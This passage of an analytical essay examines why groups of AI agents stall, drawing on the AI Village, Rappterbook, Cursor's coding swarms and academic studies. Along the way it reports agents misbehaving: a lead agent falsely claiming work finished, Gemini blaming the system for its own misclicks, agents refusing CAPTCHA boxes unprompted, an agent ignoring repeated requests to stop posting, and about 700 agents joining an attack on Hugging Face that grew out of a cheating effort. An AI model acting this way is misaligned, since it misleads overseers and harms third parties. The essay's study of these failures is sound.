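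Gong and colleagues also had each trained model talk to a copy of itself, which is closer to a typical agent group than a conversation with an untrained partner. TACT still had the highest goal score. But although it had been trained to be economical, it took more turns and used more tokens per conversation (314) than the model that learned from the larger one without suggestions (253).

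## Do agents write plans because they lack the means to act?

Agents might also write plans because they can't carry them out. An agent that can't click the right button, log in to a website or pay for a venue can still open a document and describe how it would do these things. If so, giving the same model better tools should make it write fewer plans. In one result that points this way, o1 overthought much less once researchers let it use its built-in format for tool calls.

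Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each click right 90% of the time and that a single wrong click ruins the attempt. It would complete a four-click email on 66% of attempts (0.9⁴), but a twenty-click product listing on only 12% (0.9²⁰). With 99% accuracy, it would complete the listing 82% of the time. A chat message takes one tool call and no clicks, so it nearly always goes through. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too low, but unreliable clicking still affects long tasks far more than messages.

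### Four kinds of obstacle

An agent may have no tool for the job. HurumoAI's Kyle never produced its spreadsheet because Ratliff had not given it a way to make one. In the AI Village, agents sometimes did not notice that they lacked something they needed. In May 2025, o3 found three venues in the San Francisco area for $460 to $920 and proposed to charge "the shared Agent Village credit card". According to AI Digest's model-written summary, a staff member had to explain that no such card existed, and the agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly invented an email address for its thank-you note to donors. These agents could keep planning because they had not yet reached the step that would fail, so their planning was not a response to failure.

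An agent may also have a tool but be unable to use it. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how Grok 4 struggled to write tool calls in the required format, so it had trouble even moving its mouse. When each agent had to build a personal website in October 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built Grok 4's. Staff retired Grok 4 later that month.

Some websites block bots, which is how the Village's first fundraiser lost its Reddit campaign. Tekofsky reports that Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot while the agent was commenting to earn enough karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, to post in relevant forums. But agents do not always respond to a block by writing documents. When Reddit blocked another campaign in October 2025, during a project to reduce poverty, the agents emailed more than 50 charities instead, according to AI Digest's timeline.

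Finally, an agent may have a working tool but be told not to use it, or refuse to. Some people experienced the Village's thank-you emails in December 2025 as spam, and Tekofsky says staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans. Similar rules limited outreach in the 2026 fundraiser. The Claude models also refused to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot", apparently without instruction from staff. Better tools would not help in these cases, because the agents could already send the email or tick the box.

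### The permission loop of Day 39

On Day 39 of the Village, in May 2025, the fundraiser had just ended and the agents wanted to check their totals. They tried to open a spreadsheet that o3 had shared and got a "404" error, meaning the file did not exist or they could not see it. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, which has a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, says they lost nearly an hour. Three agents reported the same error about 30 times in slightly different words.

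The agents probably just lacked permission, though they thought Google's publishing feature was broken. When o3 added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 as editors of the donation tracker, both could open it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then got the same error on a new folder, and more than 50 further messages followed. o3 wrote to the helpdesk repeatedly and got no reply. Over the next few days, staff changed the workspace settings and repaired the agents' logins, so part of the problem was real and beyond the agents' control.

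This only partly fits the idea that agents write because they can't act. The agents did send messages when other actions failed, but the action that failed was sharing a document, and they kept trying to do it. Gemini responded better to being locked out by writing its section of the final report in the chat. Staff later gave all the agents much the same advice, telling them to use the chat and their memories instead of Google Docs.

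### Gemini's T-shirt shop

Gemini 2.5 Pro's misclicks in the merchandise competition of summer 2025 fit this explanation better. Gemini wrote about the competition in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and staff added corrections. It blamed a password manager, an unresponsive "Publish" button and a series of system failures. According to the staff notes, most of these problems were its own misclicks and wrongly filled fields, although its terminal did malfunction at one point.

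While stuck, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had also emailed the helpdesk but ignored the reply. On Day 100, staff found that it was misusing the function that looks up a button's position on the screen. Gemini was writing because it could not work its tools, as the explanation predicts. It made things worse by wrongly blaming the system and spending its time looking for faults there when it needed to click more carefully.

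Accounts differ on how much Gemini lost. According to AI Digest's timeline, it never listed a product. But according to the staff notes, its shop was up 13 days before the end, and it uploaded its T-shirt with five days left, around the time staff stepped in. Gemini made four sales and a profit of $22, compared with $126 for the winner, Claude Opus 4.

### The week of debates

In September 2025, staff asked the agents to form two teams and debate each other. The debates took place in the group chat, which had always worked, and the agents needed no other tool. They still wrote preparation documents in Google Docs, even after Adam, a staff member, advised them not to. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, they completed ten debates but often forfeited speeches because they had misunderstood the timing or were busy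 on their computers.

The agents also reported bugs. On the third day, Adam told them that almost all earlier supposed bugs had been misclicks or misunderstandings of the interface, and reminded them of the goal. By the end of the week they had stopped debating and were making bug trackers, testing supposed failures and writing escalation memos. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested, which Claude Opus 4.1 took as strong support for Adam's view.

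That percentage is a poor measure of how many bugs were imaginary, because a real but intermittent fault can be hard to reproduce, and an agent can reproduce an imaginary one by repeating the same wrong click. Adam's judgement is better evidence, since staff could look into individual reports.

Even if every bug had been real, the agents could still have held debates in the chat. They had earlier held about three a day, so they probably gave up several to write their reports. This is a fairly clear case of crowding out, and a lack of means cannot explain it.

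### A blockade that did not exist

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had concluded that an adversary was sabotaging its computer, and it was documenting the supposed attacks. Staff asked all the other agents to spend a week helping it. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the other agents persuaded it to run two simple network tests before changing its firewall. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini retracted its theory. The staff message that started the week also mentioned that some agents' GitHub accounts had been banned, so the agents faced real obstacles as well as imagined ones.

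AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that after Gemini's belief in an imagined adversary was corrected, it began to accept its assigned goals again but was no better at achieving them. It still mostly misclicked, and now called everything a bug. Judging by this small test, the belief had kept Gemini from trying, but it still failed because it had trouble using the interface.

### Ninety-nine agents and one Python file

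Rappterbook is a social network for agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its developer, Kody Wildfeuer, works at Microsoft, but in *When Your AI Agents Start Writing Their Own Governance Code* (2026) he describes it as a personal project. In March 2026, he asked 99 agents for one Python file, and they produced 134 discussions. He reported this in a post in his blog series, *Field Notes from the AI Frontier*. His numbers need some care, because the same post puts one day's comments at 17,955 and also says that comments had risen from 56 to 2,042 over three days.

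Wildfeuer wanted the agents to connect eight existing parts of a Mars colony simulator. He told them to write code, not conversation, and specified the format. They proposed designs and argued about them, in one case for 84 comments, and his software found no code it could use.

The agents had no direct way to hand in a file. Wildfeuer had them post code in a discussion, where a script called a harvester would find it and save it to the project. The harvester only recognized code labelled with a filename, so it missed working Python that five agents had labelled only with the language. Wildfeuer does not say whether any of the five programs would have connected the simulator's parts. Even so, his later summary, "134 discussions, 0 code", is wrong by his own account, because those five agents did post code. A successful group would also have posted in the discussions, because that was how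 agents had to submit code.

The agents may have been able to write the file themselves, though the instructions gave them no reason to try. *The Baseball Test* (2026), a post from about a week later, lists the agents' software as Copilot CLI, a command-line coding tool that can normally edit files. They may already have used it in the first test.

In the next test, Wildfeuer asked for one small program that would rank agents by their activity. He reports in a follow-up instalment of *Field Notes from the AI Frontier* that seven agents posted versions within 45 minutes. He also found 14 versions of a survival module for the Mars simulator. The agents were still posting their code in discussions, and he let them write files directly only afterwards, so better access cannot explain why they started producing code. Wildfeuer credits clearer instructions, but the ranking program was also a smaller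 task, and he had added software that checked every ten minutes whether the agents were writing code and intervened if they weren't. By the next day, he was claiming in another *Field Notes* post that the agents had finished five tools, with about 2,700 lines of code.

Another stall followed within days, this time with better-equipped agents. *The Door Was Never Locked* (2026) describes an 18-hour run in which agents, told to stop discussing and start building, opened 13 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and wrote more than 600 comments. None of the changes reached the main version, because the agents lacked permission to merge them, and for most of the run nobody asked for it. The agents ran a prediction market on whether anyone would soon request permission, and put the chance at 35%. When one agent did, Wildfeuer merged four of the pull requests.

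Wildfeuer concludes that merging was possible all along, but only he could allow it. The agents had done real work, since each pull request contained code. They lacked a permission, and the remedy available to them was to ask for it. Wildfeuer also blames his own design, because he had the agents review code in discussion threads, where an approval could not lead to a merge.

### Did agents with better tools act more?

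Tekofsky expected Village agents that struggled with a mouse to do better on tasks they could do through text or direct connections to software. AI Digest has since run a rough test of this. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which joined on 26 January 2026, worked through Claude Code, a scaffold in which the agent types commands.

At first, this agent behaved as the explanation predicts. According to the model-written profile in AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, it proposed a concrete first version of a personality quiz while others were discussing frameworks, and created and merged dozens of pull requests while some were still working out how to use GitHub's website.

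The agent could not get past websites that blocked it by typing commands. Google's sign-in page held it up for hours at a time. GitHub hid the agent's pull requests from everyone else, so it had to coordinate more, asking other agents to copy its work and submit it again. These requests used up turns, but the code could not have been merged without them.

The profiles also count messages and computer actions. The table adds figures from AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* and AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

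| Agent | Active hours | Messages per hour | Computer actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 193 | 11 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the usual scaffold | 1,530 | 6 | 118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,038 | 21 | 176 |

The copy that used typed commands sent nearly twice as many messages per hour as the other copy of the same model. It took fewer actions, but that means little because one command can replace dozens of clicks. The comparison is imperfect because the two copies ran for different periods with different goals, and the one on the usual scaffold could evidently run scripts too. But nothing in it suggests that direct access makes an agent talk less.

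Gemini's figures fit the explanation more easily. When something blocked it, it posted hundreds of near-identical messages about waiting. One read, in part, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." But a separate chart on the same profiles gives Gemini only 1.6 messages per hour, presumably because it covers a different period, so Gemini's overall rate may mostly reflect its worst months.

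DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks first on that chart, at 16.8 messages per hour, although it has worked through text and typed commands since it joined. In November 2026, during a project to count the world's AI agents, two other agents asked it to stop posting monitoring updates, and it posted eight more after the second request. According to AI Digest's profile, it was useful when it had a bounded job, such as reviewing 40 rows of data.

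Better tools can also make unhelpful task actions much easier. In a competition to report breaking news, the Claude Code agent wrote scripts that turned old US government notices into more than 400,000 "stories". The other copy produced 845,000 fragments of writing when it could pick its own goal. Both agents had the means to act and neither was stuck in planning, but it is hard to see what the extra output achieved.

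The right tool clearly helps with particular tasks. The usual copy of Opus 4.5 once took thirteen sessions to send one email, but it fixed problems quickly when it found a better route, such as an access token for the chess site Lichess. Claudius also ran its shop better after Anthropic made changes that included giving it tools for checking prices and suppliers.

But groups can stall even when they have working tools. McEntire reports that his pipeline, which was meant to write software, stopped at the planning stage with most of its budget left. Anthropic's security researchers say that agents have excelled at using tools for some time, and that they work together efficiently when one agent can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs. The researchers say agents stumble when they have to deal with each other as peers without a clear hierarchy.

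## Do agents stall because nobody knows who should act?

In a group chat, any agent can propose an action, and usually no agent has to carry it out. If one writes "we should contact the local newspapers", the others can agree, improve the wording or draw up a list of newspapers, while each expects another to send the email. A group could stall like this even with working tools and no habit of chatting. If this is the cause, it should help to give each piece of work an owner, one agent responsible for doing it.

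The Rappterbook agents are a nearly pure example of stalling because nobody knows who should act. Any of them could have asked for permission to merge their code, and they bet on whether anyone would ask.

Uncertainty about who should act can explain a long stall only if it makes agents far less likely to act than they would be alone. Suppose each of four agents independently has a 25% chance of starting a job in each round. Nobody starts it in 32% of rounds (0.75⁴), exactly one agent does in 42%, and two or more duplicate the work in 26%. The chance that nobody has started it after five rounds is 0.3%. If each agent's chance were 1% instead, the job would wait about 25 rounds on average.

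Agents might stall for this reason. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers agents that assist the operators of a nuclear power plant. Each agent works from a snapshot of the conversation and may not know that another is already handling a problem. One agent may have a good reason to stay silent, but if they all stay silent, nobody handles the problem. Hildebrandt recommends addressing each request to a particular agent and giving each agent a role with clear limits, but does not test this design in an experiment.

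*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 show something like the human tendency to put in less effort in a group. Across 22,500 interactions, the models had to either work out an answer themselves or go along with others. But they exchanged no real messages with other agents, and accepting someone else's answer is different from leaving a job undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) also studies diffusion of responsibility, but as a cause of misbehaviour rather than stalling. It cites Naumov and Tao, who conclude that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this diffusion.

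### How "I will" becomes a commitment

Agents often do name someone to act, by writing "I will", but that may not be enough. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) explains why, using theories of human conversation. In these theories, people who work together propose an action, acknowledge the proposal, repair any misunderstanding and commit.

In one example, an agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the other replies "Confirmed". Both wrongly assume they are in the same time zone. The exchange has a proposal and an acknowledgement but no repair, in which the second agent would have asked which time zone the first meant.

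İnan and colleagues recommend keeping a record of shared commitments, separate from each agent's private memory. A commitment would enter the record only after one agent presented it and the others accepted it. For the newspapers, the entry might name the agent, the email it has to send and where the others can see the sent copy. An "I will" in the chat lacks these details, the agent that wrote it may lose it when it next condenses its memory, and the others can't tell whether to keep waiting.

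İnan and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much such a record would help. Extra acknowledgements could also make the problem worse, since some looping conversations consist almost entirely of them. An entry in a record avoids this if the software doesn't run the other agents every time one makes a change.

Even when agents know who should act, they don't always keep their commitments. The agents in CooperBench knew which features they had to build but still broke promises to each other. Most of the Village agents that had divided up the social media platforms did not keep a campaign going.

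### Twenty agents and a shared file

Cursor, which sells software for programming with AI agents, tried several ways of dividing work in large groups of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 company post by Lin, describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. Each agent would check a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status.

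The software used a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task. The lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Even when locking worked, they spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The company's follow-up post, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, compares their output to that of one to three agents.

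Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for the whole project, and according to Lin, the agents worked for long periods without making progress.

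These failures are different from talk crowding out action. An agent waiting for a lock isn't sending messages, and a small, safe edit is a task action, so counting coordination actions could miss both failures.

The waiting is also poor evidence that the agents didn't know who should act, because that information was in a file and the trouble was getting access to it. The small edits are better evidence, because the hard tasks had no owner. However, Lin also reports that the agents were avoiding conflicts, and a small change is less likely to conflict with another agent's work. An agent could therefore know that a hard task was free and still have a reason not to take it.

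### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next design separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers carried them out without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the group should continue. In the January post, Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems.

The follow-up post describes further problems with an early version, in which a planner handed its plan to an executor, a single lead agent responsible for completing it, and the executor gave tasks to workers. The group had to wait for the slowest worker and could not easily change the plan when it discovered new problems. Cursor therefore let the executor plan as well, and later removed the judge.

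This gave the project one clear owner, and the owner stalled. It slept at random, stopped running other agents and refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. It also did some of the work itself and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, since it had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, merge the results and decide when to stop.

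In Cursor's final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. It can make a subplanner responsible for part of the goal. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the code, then sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour.

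The final design differed from the shared-file design in several ways besides clear ownership. Workers could not message each other, they had separate copies of the code, and Cursor changed the models and prompts as it went. Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the surrounding software. Clear ownership may have helped a great deal, but neither post reports a comparison in which only ownership changed.

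### Was the browser any good?

The main test project was a web browser, and commits per hour are a poor measure of its quality. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reports trying to build the browser two days after the January post and getting 34 errors. embedding-shapes also checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but its post gave that impression.

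Cursor then added instructions for building it. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working window, as he describes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's homepage and his own site were legible and looked mostly correct, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

The follow-up post partly explains the broken commits. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, many agents worked on the same error and got in each other's way, so Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors. That is reasonable for a large project, as long as someone produces a working version at the end.

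After criticizing the browser that Cursor built with a large group of agents, embedding-shapes built another in three days by directing a single agent. It has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, according to Willison's *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*. The two browsers may differ greatly in what they can do, and a human steered the smaller one throughout, but much of the code from Cursor's agents may still have been unnecessary. Cursor also has a commercial interest in large groups of agents, since it planned to use the findings in its product.

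### A leader for housekeeping agents

An older experiment isolates the effect of leadership better, because it changed only the prompt. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, had three agents do chores in a simulated home, such as finding food and drink and bringing them to the coffee table. In some runs, the prompt named Agent 1 as the leader. In others, the agents were told nothing about organization, or were told to elect a new leader every ten steps.

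| Team | Leader | Steps to finish | Message tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | None | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | Appointed | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | Elected | 49.2 | 135.0 |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | None | 103.0 | 53.7 |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | Appointed | 92.9 | 59.9 |

The GPT-3.5 team finished about 10% sooner with an appointed leader, and the GPT-4 team about 5% sooner. The GPT-4 difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.20). The GPT-3.5 difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a leader can't do harm. A two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.1. The assumption is doubtful, since a team of one GPT-4 and two Llama 2 agents took longer with GPT-4 as the appointed leader (84 steps compared with 77).

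Total talk, roughly estimated as steps multiplied by tokens per step, fell by about 23% when the GPT-4 team had an appointed leader and did not change in the GPT-3.5 team. The team with elections was the fastest of the GPT-4 teams in the table, but it talked about 70% more in total than the team without a leader. The extra talk did not slow it down because the agents alternated between a phase for messages and a phase for actions, so a message never took the place of an action.

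The leader more clearly changed who gave the orders. In teams without a leader, more than half of the messages assigned tasks, corrected someone or asked for help, and fewer than a tenth asked for guidance. Agents gave each other repeated or conflicting commands. In one example, an agent told a second to keep checking the kitchen cabinets, and the second asked a third to do it. When a team had a leader, over 60% of the leader's messages were orders, and the other agents gave fewer.

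### Do newer models need a leader?

Two studies from 2026 make related comparisons with newer models, but neither repeats the housekeeping tasks. Thomas Griffiths of Princeton co-authored both of them and the older study, so the three are not fully independent.

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran groups of five agents on data analysis, debugging and extending a code library. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with 300 runs in total across five designs. Groups with one lead and four workers averaged 70% accuracy, and groups of five equals averaged 74%. The standard errors were four to five percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance, and it doesn't show that a group needs a leader.

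Their own design, LATTE, reached 80%. It keeps a shared graph of subtasks that records each one's status, the agent responsible for it, and the subtasks that must come before it. Any worker can propose a new subtask or claim one that is ready. The lead accepts or rejects proposals and can take a task away from a worker that has stopped making progress. The graph is close to the record that İnan and colleagues recommend, and letting the lead take tasks away is a useful addition because it keeps a broken commitment from blocking the work forever.

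In another version, the lead assigned all the tasks at the start and the agents could not change the graph afterwards. This version used about 1.8 times as many tokens as LATTE even though its tasks also had owners, so being able to change tasks and owners during the work seems to matter too. The researchers designed both LATTE and the tasks they tested it on, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to other work.

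In the other study, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues' *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), groups of up to five agents worked through 20 programming subtasks. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents choose their own in the other. They expected agents that chose for themselves to send more messages, spend more rounds idle and overwrite each other's files more often. They report that these groups did have communication overhead and conflicts, as we would expect if the explanation were right.

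Agents can also sit idle when everyone knows who should act. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can finish at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times as fast as one. This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers that share a job. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if *p* is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if *p* is 0.2. Even with assigned subtasks, groups gained almost nothing on the work with the most sequential steps. Most of those agents had to wait for someone else's result, and better ownership would not have helped them.

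### Does the planning just move to a manager?

Moving the planning to one agent can be worthwhile in itself. Suppose five agents each spend 40% of their turns on coordination, so the break-even multiple is 1.67. If one agent coordinates full time and the other four only work, coordination takes 20% of the turns and the multiple falls to 1.25.

How much coordination a manager saves depends on what the other agents stop doing. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups with a manager took slightly more turns than groups that debated as equals, so their managers did not reduce coordination overall. Cursor's final design restricts coordination more firmly by preventing workers from messaging each other and limiting them to one report per task.

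A manager also has to hand out work. HurumoAI had a chief executive in name only, and the coordinator in McEntire's experiment declined to delegate. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found large differences in how much models delegate. On 30 programming tasks, lead agents running on GPT-5.6 created 3.1 to 5.0 workers per task, and their teams scored 2.6 to 8.9 points higher than the same model alone. Claude Opus 4.7 created 0.3 workers per task with minimal guidance and at most 1.3 with fuller instructions.

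A lead that rarely delegates may be doing the work itself rather than stalling. The group then behaves much like a single agent, which is often good enough. The gains with GPT-5.6 suggest that delegation can produce useful work, but they are relative to a single agent, so they don't show that a team with a lead beats a team of equals.

How much an agent delegates also depends on the prompt's wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash created 1.3 workers per task with minimal guidance and 4.6 to 4.7 with fuller instructions. Lin similarly found that planners told to generate "many tasks" made only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious plans. A developer who appoints a manager and sees no improvement might try rewording the prompt before restructuring the group.

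Agents can also act together when nobody has set them up as a team. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents in separate sandboxes joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack was an offshoot of a cheating effort that one of the agents helped organize (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

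But leaders rarely emerge on their own. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) analyses 707 runs in which Qwen3.8-27B agents shared a forum and nobody assigned them roles. In only five runs, the same agent gave most of the instructions addressed to named teammates throughout.

In one of those five, the group had to find the hidden source of a groundwater contamination. One agent split up the work, settled disputes and ran a relay in which each teammate had a named step. Of the 56 instructions addressed to named teammates, it wrote 31. For part of the run, another agent was under orders to wait. The team came fourth out of ten five-agent runs, so its leader evidently didn't prevent it from working.

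## Do agents keep preparing because nothing tells them the work is done?

A group of agents can have working tools and an owner for every job and still not know when to stop preparing. Agents that write software can run tests, and a passed test is a completion signal, evidence from outside the conversation that they have met the goal. A goal such as reducing global poverty has no such signal. Kozobarich argues that agents with open-ended goals make up their own completion signals and often choose the wrong ones. For example, they may treat the number of documents they have written as progress because they can always see it.

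Each addition can also make sense by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the plain version of a project is worth 1 and each extra feature adds 0.2. Each extra works with probability 0.9, and one broken extra stops the whole project. With *k* extras, the expected value is

(1 + 0.2 × *k*) × 0.9ᵏ.

This peaks at 1.18 with four or five extras. With twelve it falls to 0.96, so the agents would have done better to add none. An agent that considers only whether the next feature would be useful has no reason to stop adding features.

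If agents keep preparing because they have no signal that the work is done, they should prepare less when they can measure their results, and agents with no goal should be especially likely to fill their time writing documents.

### The Global Data Mosaic

In August 2025, the AI Village's staff let the agents do as they pleased for three days and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for a tool that let them ask humans to do things in the physical world. Kozobarich recounts that Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a scavenger hunt as a more feasible alternative. Within five minutes, the idea had grown into the Global Data Mosaic. The plan included a dashboard, an email fallback, buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, surveys of civic infrastructure and a launch that followed the sun through 24 time zones. The agents called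 each other's ideas "brilliant", and o3 began a flowchart.

The brainstorm took only five minutes, and staff had encouraged it. According to a model-written log from AI Digest, the agents first settled on a "One Photo Challenge", in which people would each send one photo and the agents would arrange them into visual essays. They spent hours on prompt libraries, rules for curating the photos and a Twitter strategy. The Mosaic followed on Day 135.

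Kozobarich writes that the Mosaic collapsed under its own weight, but AI Digest's timeline, also model-written, describes a more ordinary failure. By then the project was a form for submitting environmental data and photos, much less than the agents had imagined. The link to the form worked only for o3, and the agents lost two full days before a human found the right address.

The agents seem to have been held back more by a lack of means than by the lack of a stopping point. A completion signal might still have helped, because the form looked finished to o3, which could open it. If the agents had agreed beforehand to call the form ready only once someone outside the group had submitted a photo, they would have known on the first day that it wasn't. They could then have set the flowchart aside and asked for help with the link.

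### A fundraiser with a visible total

In the spring of 2026, the Village's agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. This case is harder to explain that way, because the amount raised is a good measure of success and the agents could look it up at any time.

The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". Kozobarich found that they put more effort into building and promoting ways to verify the campaign than into reaching possible donors. On Day 371, when the campaign had raised $115 from three people, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), used a forum update to advertise a "state packet", a file that let other software read the campaign's status. Two days later, in AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, the agents invited readers to check the total through two donation systems, one showing $205 and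 the other $0.

Some proof was useful, since a donor would want to know who controlled the money. But the donations went straight to the charity through an established platform, so the donation page already showed this, and the packet probably added little for a human donor.

A rule also limited what else the agents could do. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro explains that they needed staff approval before any unsolicited outreach to humans and were waiting for answers to several requests. According to AI Digest's model-written log, staff introduced a tool for such requests on Day 378, but a bug lost everything the agents submitted that day.

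The rule explains why the agents did not send cold emails, and the waiting explains some of their unused time. The rule didn't require them to verify a $205 total in two places. They were free to post on X and on DEV, a site for programmers, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. In one appeal they asked other agents to tell their humans to donate, so this promotion could have reached donors, but only indirectly.

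It is unclear how much better the agents would have done on the permitted human channels. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds in 2025. If nobody was reading, another post would have raised little money, so the time spent on verification took little away from fundraising. To measure the rule's effect, staff would have to run two similar campaigns and approve reasonable requests promptly in only one.

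### Why the total did not help more

The agents used the total partly to compare themselves with the previous year, but they had the wrong figure for that year. They had seen $232 on a page made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the total reached $235, Gemini 3.1 Pro announced the win in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*. The 2025 fundraiser had raised $1,984, so they had reached 12% of that amount. A staff member corrected them on Day 378, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon had a new target of more than $2,000.

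The agents kept fundraising after passing the false target. In the same announcement, they asked for more donations before the deadline, which was sensible because their goal was to raise as much as possible. They eventually raised $510.

The agents therefore had a clear measure of results and still did a lot of paperwork. A likely reason is that the total changed too rarely to guide them. Between Day 371 and Day 373, two new donors added to it. Twelve agents working four hours a day would have put in about 96 agent-hours over those two days, or 48 per new donor. An agent could see at once whether a checking tool it had built worked, but could not tell whether a post it had written had brought in anyone.

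A group in this position lacks evidence about which of its actions help, and a better definition of "done" would not provide it. Counting the people who reach the donation page from each post might provide it, because visits are more frequent than donations. But the agents could raise that count by sending other bots to the page, so it would have to include only humans.

### A constitution of nearly 10,000 words

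Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who runs the research lab Free Systems, saw preparation grow over a longer period. The lab's *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how he gave Claude agents different goals and personalities, and a fixed pool of play-money tokens to divide in each session. Their combined demands exceeded the supply, so they had to compromise. The agents proposed, debated, amended and voted on policies. Hall also encouraged them to design their own constitution as they went.

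Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents came to spend almost all their time in full session on amendments to procedure, and little on policy. Their legal language was so dense that they worried they had created loopholes they could no longer track. Kozobarich quotes them warning against getting "bogged down in process at the expense of action", but they kept adding to the text.

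The growth averages about 800 words per session. Hall gives only the first and last lengths, so the growth could have been linear or compound. Compound growth would be roughly 40% per session, which would fit the idea that each rule creates a need for further rules.

Hall had asked for a constitution, so some of this writing was part of the task. But the policies were also part of it, and the procedural debate took almost all the time the agents could have spent on them. This case is one of the better examples of crowding out, though it is less clear that a missing completion signal was responsible. Only the constitution had no natural end. Each session had a definite job, dividing the tokens, and the agents could have seen whether they had done it.

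Weak incentives may also have mattered. Kozobarich writes that the agents had incentives to make policy, but these were tokens. Free Systems concludes from a later version of the experiment that made-up tokens "shape almost nothing". In that version, about thirty Stanford students each trained an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes on three shareholder proposals.

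The students' agents had a short agenda, a live tally and no constitution to write or amend, but they still wasted much of their effort. Many of them bribed agents that already planned to vote their way, which could not change the result. An agent may know exactly when a vote ends and still not know which action would affect the result.

Hall doesn't say how many agents were in the first experiment or which version of Claude it used, and he seems to describe a single run. His lab works quickly by design. Gilson (2026) reports in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* that it releases new research every week, mainly on Substack. The constitution is best read as a vivid observation, and someone should repeat the experiment, varying the number of sessions, the incentives and the power to amend rules one at a time.

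### More artifacts and a shorter life

*TerraLingua* (2026), the simulated world that Kozobarich compares with the Village, is a more controlled test because the researchers changed one instruction and ran each version five times. Its 20 agents start on a grid with 50 units of energy each. They lose energy at every step and die when it runs out, or after 100 steps at most. They can eat food, reproduce and write artifacts, which are short texts that other agents can find and edit.

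An agent can take only one action per step, though it can also send a message. Writing an artifact counts as an action, so it uses a step in which the agent could have moved toward food. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from early 2025.

| What the prompt added to the rules | Artifacts per agent | Average length of run (limit 3,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 | 1,590 steps |
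| Minimal guidance to understand the environment | 5.31 | 1,671 steps |
| Encouragement to be creative and innovate | 9.62 | 108 steps |

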